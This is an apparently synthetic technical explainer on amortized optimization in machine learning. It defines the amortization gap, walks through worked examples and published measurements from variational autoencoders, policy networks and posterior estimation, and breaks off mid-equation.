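# Amortized optimization and the amortization gap in learned planners

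## Predicting solutions instead of computing them

Amortized optimization is a family of machine-learning methods for problems that recur many times in slightly different forms. Engineers train a model on many instances of a problem, then use it to predict solutions to new ones instead of solving each from scratch. Much of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how to act, works this way, as does much of probabilistic modelling.

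Suppose a courier firm wants to order each day's delivery stops to minimize driving time. Route-planning software can compare many orders and keep the best one it finds, repeating this search every morning. Alternatively, the firm can train a network on several years of address lists to output a route directly from a new list. Most of the work is then done in advance, and each morning's route takes one quick calculation, though it may be somewhat worse than the software's.

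Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, supplies a vocabulary for this. The context x is whatever describes the instance, here the list of addresses. A solution y is a candidate answer, here a route. The objective f(y; x) gives the cost of solution y on context x. Lower is better, and where a problem comes with rewards, the cost is the reward with its sign reversed. The best solution is

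y*(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x),

that is, the y with the lowest cost for this x. The distribution of contexts, p(x), describes which instances turn up and how often: lists of twenty to forty stops in one particular town, say. The amortized map ŷ(x) is a model with adjustable weights θ, the same weights for every context, and training tunes them until ŷ(x) comes close to y*(x) for contexts drawn from p(x). A map is therefore good or bad relative to some p(x), and a network that plans well for this town may do badly in the next. Amos restricts the formal treatment to solutions made of unconstrained real numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints. An order of stops falls outside that restriction, though the vocabulary still fits.

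### Direct optimization and amortization

Direct optimization computes a solution for the instance at hand. With a smooth objective the usual tool is gradient descent: start from a guess and repeat the update

y ← y − α ∇f(y; x),

where ∇f is the direction in which the cost rises fastest and α is a step size. For a board game the usual tool is tree search, which unrolls possible moves and replies from the current position and picks the move with the best prospects. Beren Millidge's essay *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* defines the two approaches by when the optimizing happens. A direct optimizer does it on meeting the situation, and more computing time generally buys a better answer. In an amortized system it happened during training, and a new case gets one pass through the network, so the quality of the answer depends on how well the network generalizes. (Millidge goes on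 to draw conclusions about the safety of the two kinds of system.)

The essay adds that even with unlimited computation, the two would reach different answers. The direct optimizer would find the true optimum, while the amortized one would find the best fit to the solutions in its training data. One commenter objected that this depends on how the computation is used, since it could also go into generating more training data. The objection seems right when a simulator can supply unlimited new cases, but Millidge's claim holds for a network trained on a fixed dataset.

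Many systems mix the two. Millidge gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. One learned component picks out promising moves for the search, and another estimates how good a position is, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game.

The word "amortize" comes from finance, where it means to spread a cost over time. Amos traces its use for optimization to the literature on variational inference, which does Bayesian statistics by optimization. Given an observation such as an image, a statistician wants the probability distribution over the hidden causes that might have produced it. The exact distribution is usually too hard to compute, so the statistician searches a simple family of distributions for the one that fits best. This requires solving a separate optimization problem for each observation. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*,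 proposed doing computation upfront to answer a wide range of later queries quickly.

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that people reuse earlier inferences. A general-purpose inference algorithm is memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. But someone who has deciphered a puzzle picture, such as the paper's example of a hidden dalmatian, recognizes it instantly afterward. In one experiment, 146 people guessed which officers in a military hierarchy had defected. When an easier question came before a harder one that contained it, people's answers to the two were modestly correlated (0.28). The correlation disappeared when the harder question came first. Reuse in that study consists of storing particular answers and recombining them. By 2018, when Marino, Yue and Mandt published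 *Iterative Amortized Inference*, "amortized" had its present meaning, in which a learned model replaces the separate optimization for each example.

### Two ways to train the map

If solutions to many instances are already known, the map can be trained by regression. Training then minimizes the average over p(x) of ‖y*(x) − ŷ(x)‖², the squared distance between the known solution and the predicted one. In robotics and control, this is called behavioural cloning, where a network learns to reproduce an expert's action in each state. Regression doesn't require evaluating the objective, which helps when evaluation is slow, and behavioural cloning works even when the expert's objective is unknown.

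Its weaknesses follow from the same fact. Solved examples can be hard to collect. Squared distance penalizes errors of equal size equally, although an error in one direction may be harmless and an equal error in another may cause a crash. And when a context has several good solutions, regression tends to predict their average. If half the recorded drivers pass a lake on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest squared error goes through the lake.

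Objective-based training needs no solved examples. It minimizes the average of f(ŷ(x); x), the objective value of the map's own predictions. Each step computes how f changes with the prediction and how the prediction changes with the weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce f. Amos points out that this is close to direct optimization. If there is only one context and the model simply outputs its weights, objective-based training is ordinary gradient descent on that one problem. Amortization uses the same descent to update weights shared by all contexts instead of a single solution. Training can settle in a poor local optimum of f, and it usually requires an objective with usable gradients.

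Under both methods the finished map takes x and returns y. Whatever the objective contributed, it contributed through the weights.

### Policies, value functions and world models

Planning over time needs three more terms. At each step a system is in some state x, a controller applies an action u, a reward r(x, u) follows, and the system moves to a next state x′. A policy π maps states to actions. A value function predicts total future reward under some policy: V(x) does so from a state, and Q(x, u) from a state and a first action. The two are connected by

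Q(x, u) = r(x, u) + the expected value of V(x′).

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state x′ from the current state x and an action u. A controller can use it to plan directly. The controller simulates sequences of actions, executes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the resulting state.

Given a good estimate of Q, the best action in state x is the u that maximizes Q(x, u). A program can try every action if there are only five, but for a humanoid robot with a continuous torque at each joint, it has to solve an optimization problem in every state, many times a second. Setting f(u; x) = −Q(x, u) gives this problem the same form as the courier's, with the state as the context and the action as the solution. Deterministic policy gradient methods, a widely used group of reinforcement-learning algorithms, train a policy network π(x) to maximize the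 average of Q(x, π(x)) over the states in their data. This is objective-based training in the sense above, and the policy is an amortized map that predicts the action that maximizes Q in each state.

Q is itself a learned estimate, usually trained alongside the policy by requiring that the value of an action equal the immediate reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. A policy can therefore go wrong because it misses the maximum of Q or because the action that maximizes Q is bad in reality. The amortization gap, defined with −Q as the objective, measures only the first of these errors.

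In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) also count the value network as amortized, since a program could instead compute the values afresh by working backwards from possible futures. They classify algorithms by whether they produce a single-step policy or a sequence of actions, and by whether they optimize for each state or learn a map from states to solutions. Standard reinforcement learning without a world model learns a policy, while planning algorithms optimize a sequence of actions for each state. Almost no methods in 2020 learned a map from a state to an entire plan, which the paper suggested as a way to reduce the computation that planning requires.

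### Fully and semi-amortized models

All the maps so far are fully amortized, which in Amos's definition means that the model does not access the objective f when it runs. A semi-amortized model does access it, typically over several steps. The simplest version learns a starting point and then takes K steps of gradient descent on f(y; x) for the instance at hand. More elaborate versions also learn the update rule. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) give the policy network the state, its current proposal for the action, and the gradient of the objective at that proposal, and the network returns an improved proposal. They call the ordinary one-pass policy "direct amortization", which means full amortization and is unrelated to direct optimization.

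With K = 0 the semi-amortized model reduces to a fully amortized one, and with a large K and an uninformative starting point it is hard to tell from direct optimization. Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, work out what the steps are worth in a simple setting. Their system stores a grid of solved instances, looks up the nearest one to the new context, and refines its solution with K gradient steps. For well-behaved bowl-shaped objectives (strongly convex ones), the number of stored solutions that suffices for an error of at most ε grows like

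(ρ^K / ε)^d,

where d is how many numbers describe a context and ρ, which is below one, reflects how fast gradient descent converges. Take d = 10 and ρ = 0.9. Each extra step at run time then cuts the required memory by about two thirds, whereas halving the permitted error with no extra steps multiplies it by about a thousand. The result concerns nearest-neighbour lookup, and a neural network that exploits regularities between instances may need far less, but it does suggest why a little refinement can replace a great deal of stored experience.

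Refinement makes training harder because the learning signal has to pass back through every step. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) shows both the benefit of refinement and this difficulty. On its test problem, a fully amortized network did substantially worse than the iterative learned methods. A semi-amortized network trained end to end reduced the objective to 24.43 with ten steps, but longer chains exceeded GPU memory. Training one step at a time avoided that limit and reached 24.04 with twenty steps.

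### What the prediction saves

Approximate answers are useful because they are faster to compute. Amos timed the encoder of a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses images into short codes. For each image, the encoder predicts the distribution over codes that variational inference would otherwise search for. Prediction took 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 images of handwritten digits, while solving the same problems from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Amos puts the ratio at 25,000 (the rounded times give 20,000). Training such a model requires these solutions at every iteration, possibly for millions of iterations, so it could take months without the encoder's predictions and hours with them.

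The second test used a simulated humanoid whose state has 45 numbers and whose action has 17 torques. The policy network predicted actions for a batch of 1,000 states in 0.65 milliseconds, about 1,000 times faster than maximizing Q separately for each state and about 700 times faster than a planner that used a world model to look three steps ahead.

These ratios depend on the baseline, which was Adam, a general-purpose gradient method (run for 2,000 iterations on the images). A specialized solver might have been faster. The humanoid test scored actions using the learned Q itself. Amos warns that optimizing Q directly can exploit its errors and produce actions that score well on the estimate but fail on the real system, and sets this problem aside for simplicity.

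The gain also shrinks when the user requires a fixed accuracy. In *Meta Optimal Transport*, Amos, Luise and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the optimal way to move one distribution of mass onto another, then used its prediction as the starting point for a standard solver. The prediction took about 0.05 milliseconds. The solver then reached the required accuracy 1.96 times faster on digit images, and 11.3 times faster on problems laid out on a sphere, than when it started from zero.

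None of these figures includes the computation used in training, which reduces the total only if the model is then used on enough instances. *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) measures computation by the number of times candidate molecules are scored, since each scoring may require a computationally intensive simulation. Its model used about 50,000 scorings in training and none afterwards. A method that used 1,000 scorings on every new problem would exceed that total at the fifty-first problem. A laboratory with only ten problems would need just 10,000 scorings to solve them one by one.

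### Where the objective sits

A planner's objective can be stored in its weights, supplied in its input, or applied at run time. It is in the weights if the courier's network learned from routes chosen to save time and nothing else in the system refers to time. It is part of the input x if the dispatcher enters the relative importance of time and fuel along with the addresses, and the network trained on many such settings. It is applied at run time if the system scores candidate routes while it plans. If the firm later decides to save fuel, the first system receives the same input and returns the same route, the second receives a new context that may be unlike those it trained on, and the third scores its candidates by the new objective.

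## What the amortization gap measures

If the courier's network proposes a 62-minute route on a morning when a 57-minute route exists, its amortization gap on that morning's list is five minutes. The measure comes from research on variational autoencoders, where an answer can fall short for two reasons, and researchers wanted to know which one accounted for more of the shortfall.

### Two sources of error in an encoder

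Alongside its encoder, a variational autoencoder has a decoder, a second network that describes how a hidden code z produces an observation x, such as an image. The exact distribution over codes, which the encoder approximates, follows from Bayes's rule:

p(z | x) = p(x, z) / p(x),

where p(x) is the total of p(x, z) over all possible codes. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, explain when this total is out of reach. If z takes one of K values, a program can try all K of them. If z is a list of real numbers, the total becomes an integral, and with neural networks inside it there is generally no way to compute it exactly.

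Variational inference scores each candidate distribution q(z) by the evidence lower bound, L[q], which is the average of log p(x, z) − log q(z) over codes drawn from q. The score is useful because of the identity

log p(x) = L[q] + KL(q ‖ p(z | x)).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q is from the exact answer. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Since log p(x) doesn't depend on q, raising L[q] brings q closer to the exact answer. The image is the context, the numbers that specify q are the solution, and the objective to minimize is −L[q].

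Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the shortfall log p(x) − L[q] into two parts. One part arises because the family of allowed distributions is too poor. A common choice is the factorized Gaussian, which gives each number in the code its own bell curve, independent of the others. No member of that family can represent two separate clusters of plausible codes. The rest of the shortfall arises because the encoder picks a poor member of the family. Let q* be the best member for this particular image. Adding and subtracting L[q*] gives

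log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

The left side is the inference gap. The first bracket is the approximation gap and the second is the amortization gap.

A researcher can measure the amortization gap by evaluating the same objective at the encoder's answer and at q*, the best answer in the family, and taking the difference. The gap does not contain log p(x), the quantity that makes the problem intractable. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019), in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, write the gap equivalently as the encoder's KL divergence from the exact answer minus that of q*.

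### The measurements of 2018

Cremer and colleagues trained autoencoders on three image collections and then solved for q* separately on a sample of training images, 1,000 from each of the first two collections and 100 from the third. Each optimization started from the prior (the distribution of codes before anyone sees an image), so it did not use the encoder's output. It stopped when the average score had not improved for ten consecutive checks, made every 100 steps. For log p(x), which only the approximation gap requires, they took the higher of two lower-bound estimates. In a check on simulated data, the main estimator was accurate to within 0.1 nats for the first two collections and 1 nat for the third. A difference of one nat in log-probability is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

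With the factorized Gaussian, the gaps in nats were:

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| 3-bit CIFAR (simplified colour photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

The amortization gap increases down the table partly because the images get larger, with 3,072 bits to account for in a photograph and only 784 in a digit. Per bit, the gap still grows about sevenfold from digits to photographs. A richer family of distributions did not help with the photographs. The model that used one had an approximation gap of only 1.60 nats but an amortization gap of 42.12 nats.

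Increasing the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST. This experiment was not run on the photographs. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of encoder size, because each encoder had a newly trained decoder, and the decoder determines the objective. On Fashion-MNIST, the approximation gap also rose from 3.06 to 3.65 nats.

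Another of their experiments avoids this problem by freezing one MNIST decoder and training new encoders for it. An encoder with no hidden layers had an amortization gap of 43.22 nats with the factorized Gaussian. Replacing the Gaussian with a flow, which uses small networks to bend a Gaussian into more complicated shapes, reduced the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.43 nats, as expected. But it reduced the amortization gap by much more, to 12.86 nats. The flow's networks evidently compensated for some of the encoder's limitations. Cremer and colleagues conclude that some published improvements credited to richer families of distributions may have come from better amortization.

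They also found that the approximation gap shrinks as hidden layers are added to the decoder, from 3.90 nats with none to 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four. A flexible decoder can learn to make its exact answers nearly Gaussian, which leaves the encoder's mistakes as the main remaining error. The relative size of the two gaps therefore depends partly on training both networks together, and it may not carry over to a problem whose objective is fixed in advance.

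### The general form

The subtraction works for any objective. For a context x, the amortization gap is

f(ŷ(x); x) − f(y*(x); x),

where y*(x) is the best solution among those the system is allowed to output. It is never negative, and it is zero whenever the prediction is as good as the best solution. Averaging over p(x) gives the mean gap. Both terms use the objective for which the map was trained, and the result has that objective's units: minutes for the courier, nats for the autoencoder, reward for a robot. Doubling every cost doubles the gap, so gaps on differently scaled objectives are not comparable.

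The restriction to allowed solutions also matters for policies. Many policy networks output a mean and a spread for each action, which define a Gaussian distribution. Marino and colleagues therefore compare the network with the best Gaussian policy. Any loss from using Gaussians counts as approximation error.

A small example can be solved completely. Let x lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and let the objective be

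f(y; x) = (y − x²)².

The best solution is y*(x) = x², at a cost of zero. Suppose the amortized map can only be a straight line, ŷ(x) = a + bx. Training minimizes the average of (a + bx − x²)² over the interval. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives

a + b/2 = 1/3 and a/2 + b/3 = 1/4,

so b = 1 and a = −1/6. The best line is x − 1/6. Its gap at x is (x² − x + 1/6)², and the average of this over the interval is

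1/30 − 1/18 + 1/36 = 1/180, or about 0.0056.

The gap varies across the interval. It is 1/36 at both ends, 1/144 in the middle, and zero near x = 0.21 and x = 0.79, where the line crosses the curve. More training data would not reduce the mean gap, because the line is already the best one for the whole interval. A map with an x² term would remove the gap completely. Enough refinement at run time would also remove it. One gradient step on f with step size 1/4 halves the error in y, which reduces the mean gap to 1/720.

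An approximation gap would appear if the system could not output any y above 1/2. At x = 1, the best allowed solution would then have an objective value of 1/4, however well the map was trained. The amortization gap would be only the amount by which the objective value of the map's output exceeded 1/4.

### How researchers use the measure now

Recent work has extended the measure beyond image models, for example to sparse autoencoders, which are used to interpret neural networks. A sparse autoencoder represents each of a network's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Finding the best combination is an optimization problem called sparse coding, and the autoencoder's encoder predicts the answer in a single pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) argues that the usual encoder, a linear map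 followed by a simple nonlinearity, has an inherent gap. In its tests on synthetic data, sparse coding outperformed the standard encoder, and so did encoders with more layers in some cases. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses the same measure and notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to find an optimal combination for every activation. When the gap is nonzero, a feature missing from the encoder's output may still belong in the best combination.

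In other cases the gap can be traced to a particular design choice. A neural process is a network that reads a set of data points and predicts the function behind them. The common design averages a feature vector over the points, which discards information about the features' spread. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) shows that, in a one-dimensional case, the part of the gap due to misjudged variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/n for n data points under this design. Averaging products of features as well restores the missing information and improves the rate to 1/n². In the paper's experiments the gap shrank somewhat more slowly, with fitted exponents of −0.81 for the first design and −1.75 for the second.

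Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, try to reduce the gap without optimization at run time. A second network takes each image as input and adjusts the encoder's weights for it. If the adjustments are all zero, the adjusted encoder is identical to the original, so its best achievable score cannot be worse than the original's. This applies to what the network can represent, and they note that it doesn't guarantee better results after training.

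To isolate the amortization gap, they generated 5,000 observations from a known formula and used that formula as the decoder, so the encoder was the only learned part. Both encoders had the same objective and the same q* for every observation, so any difference in their scores was a difference in amortization gap. They report that the adaptive encoder reduced the gap. On real images, they had to learn the decoder as well and could compare only the scores on held-out images. The adaptive version scored consistently higher, but these scores also depend on the quality of the decoder, so they are weaker evidence about the gap.

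The term is also now used more loosely. *CogFormer* (2026) trains one network to infer the parameters of many cognitive models and compares it with a baseline dedicated to a single posterior. Across three families of models, the network's error stayed within about 15% of the baseline's. The distributions for individual parameters were nearly the same, but the joint distributions differed detectably. The paper calls this difference an amortization gap and reports that more simulated training data reduces it. This gap measures how much worse the network does than a narrower system because its task is broader, so it could be small even if both were far from the best possible answer. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) stays closer to the original sense. It bounds the gap when training gives some simulated datasets more weight than others, and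 recovers the standard gap when all weights are equal.

### Training error, test error and the gap

The amortization gap is different from the generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's performance on test data and on training data. The figures from Cremer and colleagues in the table above all come from training images. Their encoders had been trained on these images many times and still returned worse answers than a separate optimization did.

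For a fixed objective the two quantities have a simple relation. On any set of contexts, the average cost of the map's predictions equals the average cost of the best solutions plus the mean amortization gap. Subtracting the training average from the test average gives

generalization gap = (mean amortization gap on test data − mean amortization gap on training data) + (best average cost on test data − best average cost on training data).

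The second bracket measures how much harder the test problems are than the training problems. It is close to zero when both sets are large and come from the same distribution. The generalization gap is then the increase in amortization gap from training data to test data, so it excludes any amortization gap common to both.

The straight line shows both extremes. The line x − 1/6, fitted to the whole interval, has a mean gap of 1/180 on training and test data alike, so its generalization gap is zero. Now suppose the training data consists of only two points, x = 0 and x = 1. The best line is ŷ(x) = x, which passes through both solutions exactly. Its amortization gap on the training data is zero, while on the whole interval it averages 1/30, six times that of the other line. (Contexts outside the training range, where the gap can grow much further, are a separate problem.)

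A larger encoder can move a model from the first situation toward the second. Cremer and colleagues tracked the gaps during training on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images. The approximation gap was roughly equal on training and validation images, but the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. When log p(x) was estimated independently of the encoder, a model with a larger encoder and a model with a flow described the validation images about equally well. But the larger encoder's own score on those images was much lower, because its extra capacity had gone partly into answers that suited only the training set.

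Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, found that the damage can extend to the decoder. On MNIST test images, a larger encoder increased the inference gap from 8.54 to 11.32 nats and lowered the estimated log p(x) by 0.5 nats. With two variants of the training objective, log p(x) fell by 0.77 and 0.64 nats. The paper reports only the inference gap here, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from amortization. The stable approximation gap in the earlier Fashion-MNIST experiment suggests that most of it did.

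They attribute this to the encoder regularizing the decoder. Joint training rewards a decoder for assigning high probability to the data and penalizes it when the encoder cannot find good codes. If the encoder must give similar images similar codes, training discourages decoders that need each training image to have its own separate code. A very flexible encoder removes that pressure, so the decoder can overfit.

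To test this, Shu and colleagues added random noise to the encoder's training images. Under such noise, the best encoder with unlimited capacity gives each image a compromise between the answers for nearby training images, and more noise makes its map from images to answers smoother. One version of this method reduced the MNIST test inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats and improved log p(x) by about 0.5. On Caltech 101 Silhouettes, a small collection of object outlines, the gap fell from 28.90 to 23.40. On handwritten characters from many alphabets, log p(x) improved by a nat, but the inference gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56. Too much noise made the models underfit.

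A smaller amortization gap on training data means that the map solves familiar instances more accurately. This is not always an improvement, because the map may not have learned anything that applies to new instances. Testing for that requires a separate measurement on held-out contexts.

### Measuring the gap in a planner

In the straight-line example anyone can write down y*(x). For most planning problems nobody knows it, and researchers substitute the output of a slower method, the reference solver. If that output is y_ref, then

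measured gap = true gap − (f(y_ref; x) − f(y*(x); x)).

The measured gap is smaller than the true gap by exactly the amount that the reference solution is worse than the optimum. In the courier example, the network's route takes 62 minutes and the optimal route takes 57, so the true gap is five minutes. If the route-planning software used as the reference finds a 60-minute route, the measured gap is two minutes. If it finds only a 63-minute route, the measured gap is −1 minute, and the network appears to beat the optimum.

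Optimizing each instance separately can fail even on well-defined problems. *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) concerns iterated function systems, small sets of transformations that draw a fractal when applied repeatedly. Its network predicts the transformations from the picture. Optimization gave better results when it started from the prediction than from random starts, even when the random starts had twice the budget. On an external benchmark, refined predictions matched the average accuracy of a leading per-image optimizer and failed less often, although the optimizer found a closer fit on most systems. Neither method would be the right reference for every picture. It is safer to run several solvers from several starting points, include the network's own prediction among the candidates, and keep whichever has the lowest objective value.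 The measured gap then cannot be negative, but it remains a lower bound on the true gap.

The choice of starting point affects how tight the bound is. Marino and colleagues estimated the gaps of policy networks on simulated robots by running gradient ascent from the policy's output in 100 random states. This measures how much a policy could gain from local adjustment. Gradient ascent can miss a better action on the far side of a low-value region, and they found states where the objective had several separate peaks.

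The objective in those experiments was also a learned estimate of Q, which may be biased, and each training method produced a different estimate. Marino and colleagues caution that gaps measured on different value functions are hard to compare. On average, though, their iterative policies had smaller gaps than ordinary policies in every environment they tested.

Researchers sometimes avoid scoring solutions altogether and ask how closely the planner's output matches the reference's. Ties make this misleading. Consider the objective

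f(y; x) = (y² − x)²

at x = 1, where y = 1 and y = −1 are equally good. Suppose the reference solver returns 1. A map that returns −1 has a gap of zero but a squared distance of 4 from the reference. A map that returns 0 has a squared distance of only 1, and its gap is 1. Judged by distance, the worse map wins.

Distance can mislead even when the best solution is unique. Near a smooth minimum, if d is the difference between the prediction and the best solution, the gap is approximately

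½ dᵀ H d,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, which describes how steeply the cost rises in each direction. With f = y₁² + 100y₂², an error of 0.1 in y₁ costs 0.01, while the same error in y₂ costs 1. Amos makes this point about regression training, and it applies equally to evaluation. If the cost is nearly flat around the best action, a planner can be far from the reference and lose almost nothing.

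In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Marino and colleagues plotted a state where the ordinary policy's action was far from the best one, but the relative difference in the objective was small. Across their experiments, the gaps had a negligible effect on how well finished policies performed. They mattered more during training, because a policy that misses the actions with the highest estimated value doesn't collect data about them.

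When actions are discrete, the usual shortcut is to report the percentage of states in which the planner and the reference choose the same action. This percentage can rank planners in the wrong order because it ignores how much reward each disagreement loses. Suppose one planner agrees with the reference in 95% of states and loses 10 points of reward in each of the others, for a mean gap of 0.5. A second planner agrees in only 60% of states but loses 0.1 points in each of the others, for a mean gap of 0.04. To calculate these gaps, the researcher needs the reference to evaluate the planner's chosen action, as well as its own, in every state where the two disagree.

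## How the gap grows on unfamiliar problems

The straight line x − 1/6 has a mean gap of 1/180 between 0 and 1, the interval used for training. At x = 2, with the same objective (y − x²)², the line returns 11/6 and the best solution is 4, so the gap is (13/6)², or about 4.69. That is 845 times the training mean. At x = 3 the gap is about 38. Since the map and the objective are unchanged, the whole increase comes from distribution shift, a difference between the contexts in training and those in use.

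### A bound from smoothness

A simple bound limits how fast the gap can grow if the objective's gradient, the prediction and the best solution all change gradually. The objective f must be β-smooth in y, meaning its gradient changes by at most β per unit of y. Its minimum must be unconstrained, so the gradient there is zero. As the context x changes, the prediction ŷ(x) may move by at most L per unit of x, and the best solution y*(x) by at most K.

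Let x₀ be the training context nearest to x, at distance d, and let e be the distance between ŷ(x₀) and y*(x₀). Going from ŷ(x) to y*(x) by way of the two solutions at x₀ covers a distance of at most Ld + e + Kd. A solution at distance s from the minimum costs at most (β/2)s² more than the minimum, because the gradient starts at zero there and grows no faster than β. Therefore

gap at x ≤ (β/2)(e + (L + K)d)².

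For the straight line at x = 2, the nearest training context is x₀ = 1, so d = 1 and e = 1/6. The objective has β = 2, the line has L = 1, and the slope of x² is at most 4 between 1 and 2. The bound is (1/6 + 5)², or about 26.7, nearly six times the true gap. The bound is loose because it also covers cases where the prediction and the best solution move in opposite directions, whereas here both rise.

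Training performance affects the bound only through e. When d is small compared with e/(L + K), the training error dominates and the bound stays close to its value at x₀. At larger distances, the other term dominates and grows with the square of the distance, however small e is.

Shu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that adding noise of level σ to an encoder's training images keeps its L below a multiple of 1/σ². A lower L means a smoother map and a lower bound, but smoothness can also make the true gap larger. In the example, the smoothest possible map is a constant, and the best constant is 1/3. At x = 2, its bound is about 21.8, lower than the line's, but its true gap is about 13.4, almost three times the line's, because a constant can't follow the solution as x changes.

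### Why the bound often fails for planning

Suppose the courier's two best routes differ only in how they cross a river. One takes 50 minutes plus the queue at the bridge, and the other takes 57 minutes by the ring road. When the queue passes seven minutes, the best route switches from the bridge to the ring road. An arbitrarily small change in the queue can therefore change the best route by a fixed distance, however that distance is measured, so K is unbounded and the inequality gives no bound.

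The gap can stay small even when the best solution jumps. If the queue is 7.1 minutes and the network still proposes the bridge, the courier loses only 0.1 minutes. More generally, suppose the cost of any fixed plan changes by at most M per unit of context. A plan with gap g at x₀ then has a gap of at most g + 2Md at distance d from x₀, because its own cost can rise by Md while the cost of the best alternative falls by Md. This bound doesn't need K, but it applies only if the map returns the same plan at both contexts.

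It also requires costs to change gradually, and in planning they often don't. Closing the bridge alters one entry in the road map and makes the old route impossible. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning move into a losing one. When two answers are nearly tied, a map trained by regression may also blend them, as in the earlier example of the path through the lake.

Amos notes that amortization methods usually assume a solution map that is smooth almost everywhere. He writes that fully amortized models tend to work best when solutions are predictable and the range of contexts isn't too large. A road network with closures can violate both conditions even when it differs from a familiar network by a single edge.

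### New data from the same source

The gap grows somewhat even without any distribution shift, because new contexts are rarely identical to training contexts. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, measured this growth in variational autoencoders, using test images from the same distribution as the training images. For comparison, they froze the decoder and retrained the encoder on the test images. The test score got steadily worse during training with the ordinary encoder but hardly worsened with the retrained one. This agrees with Cremer and colleagues' finding that the encoder overfits more than the decoder.

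The retrained encoder is itself an amortized map, so it may fall short of the true optimum. Zhang and colleagues show the comparison only in graphs, but another of their experiments gives a numerical lower bound on the gap. They continued training the encoder on an equal mixture of real images and images generated by the frozen decoder. This improved the test score on black-and-white digits from 0.200 to 0.187 bits per pixel, or about 10 bits per image, and the score on colour photographs by about 61 bits per image. Since the decoder didn't change, the original encoder's gap on test images must have been at least this large.

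They also tried the noise method of Shu and colleagues on the same digits. A moderate amount of noise gave 0.191 bits per pixel, and the largest amount gave 0.201, slightly worse than no noise. On the photographs only the smallest amount helped, and by just 0.001.

A related problem affects neural posterior estimation, a method for inferring the hidden parameters of a scientific model. A researcher draws parameters from a prior distribution, simulates a dataset from each draw, and trains a network to assign high probability to the parameters that produced each dataset. The dataset is the context, and the solution is a probability distribution over parameters. If the network can represent the exact posterior (the distribution that Bayes's rule gives for that dataset), its amortization gap is the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the network's output.

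This measure penalizes overconfidence severely. Suppose the exact posterior for one parameter is a bell curve and the network returns a bell curve with the right centre. The gap is about 1.8 nats if the network's curve is ten times too wide, and about 47 nats if it is ten times too narrow.

Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, describes how ordinary training encourages posteriors that are too narrow. The training score improves without limit as the network concentrates probability on the exact parameters that generated each training dataset, and the usual networks are flexible enough to do this. The resulting confidence isn't justified on held-out data. Stopping early helps, but it tends to leave the centre of the posterior underfitted and its spread overfitted. Regier instead fits the centre on one part of the data and learns the spread from the errors on another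 part. This improved the held-out score in synthetic tests and in an application to cosmology.

### Data that the simulator would not produce

Real data often look unlike anything in the simulations. The exact posterior is still well defined, because Bayes's rule applies to any dataset the model allows, however improbable. So the objective stays the same, and only the context is unfamiliar. The usual standard for comparison is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of slower methods that sample from the posterior afresh for each dataset.

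If the model misdescribes the world, MCMC still targets the posterior that the model implies. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortized inference, points out that a network's output may instead reflect the training distribution and the biases of the architecture, and may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian answer. The scientist then has an amortization error on top of any error in the model.

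Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, studied a case where the exact answer is known. The model has ten unknown parameters, each with a standard normal prior, and the data consist of one noisy measurement of each. The exact posterior for each parameter is a bell curve of fixed width centred at half the measured value, so the map from data to solution is very simple. The researchers trained a network on 1,024 simulated datasets centred on zero, then tested it on data centred at each whole number from 0 to 11.

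From 2 onward, the network's distributions narrowed to almost zero width around wrong values. A dataset with all ten values equal to 2 is not far outside the training range. Under the model, about 3% of datasets lie at least as far from the centre, though in scattered directions. K was small here, so the errors came from how the network behaves between and beyond its training points.

Mishra and colleagues then added a second training signal. By Bayes's rule,

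p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | x) = p(x)

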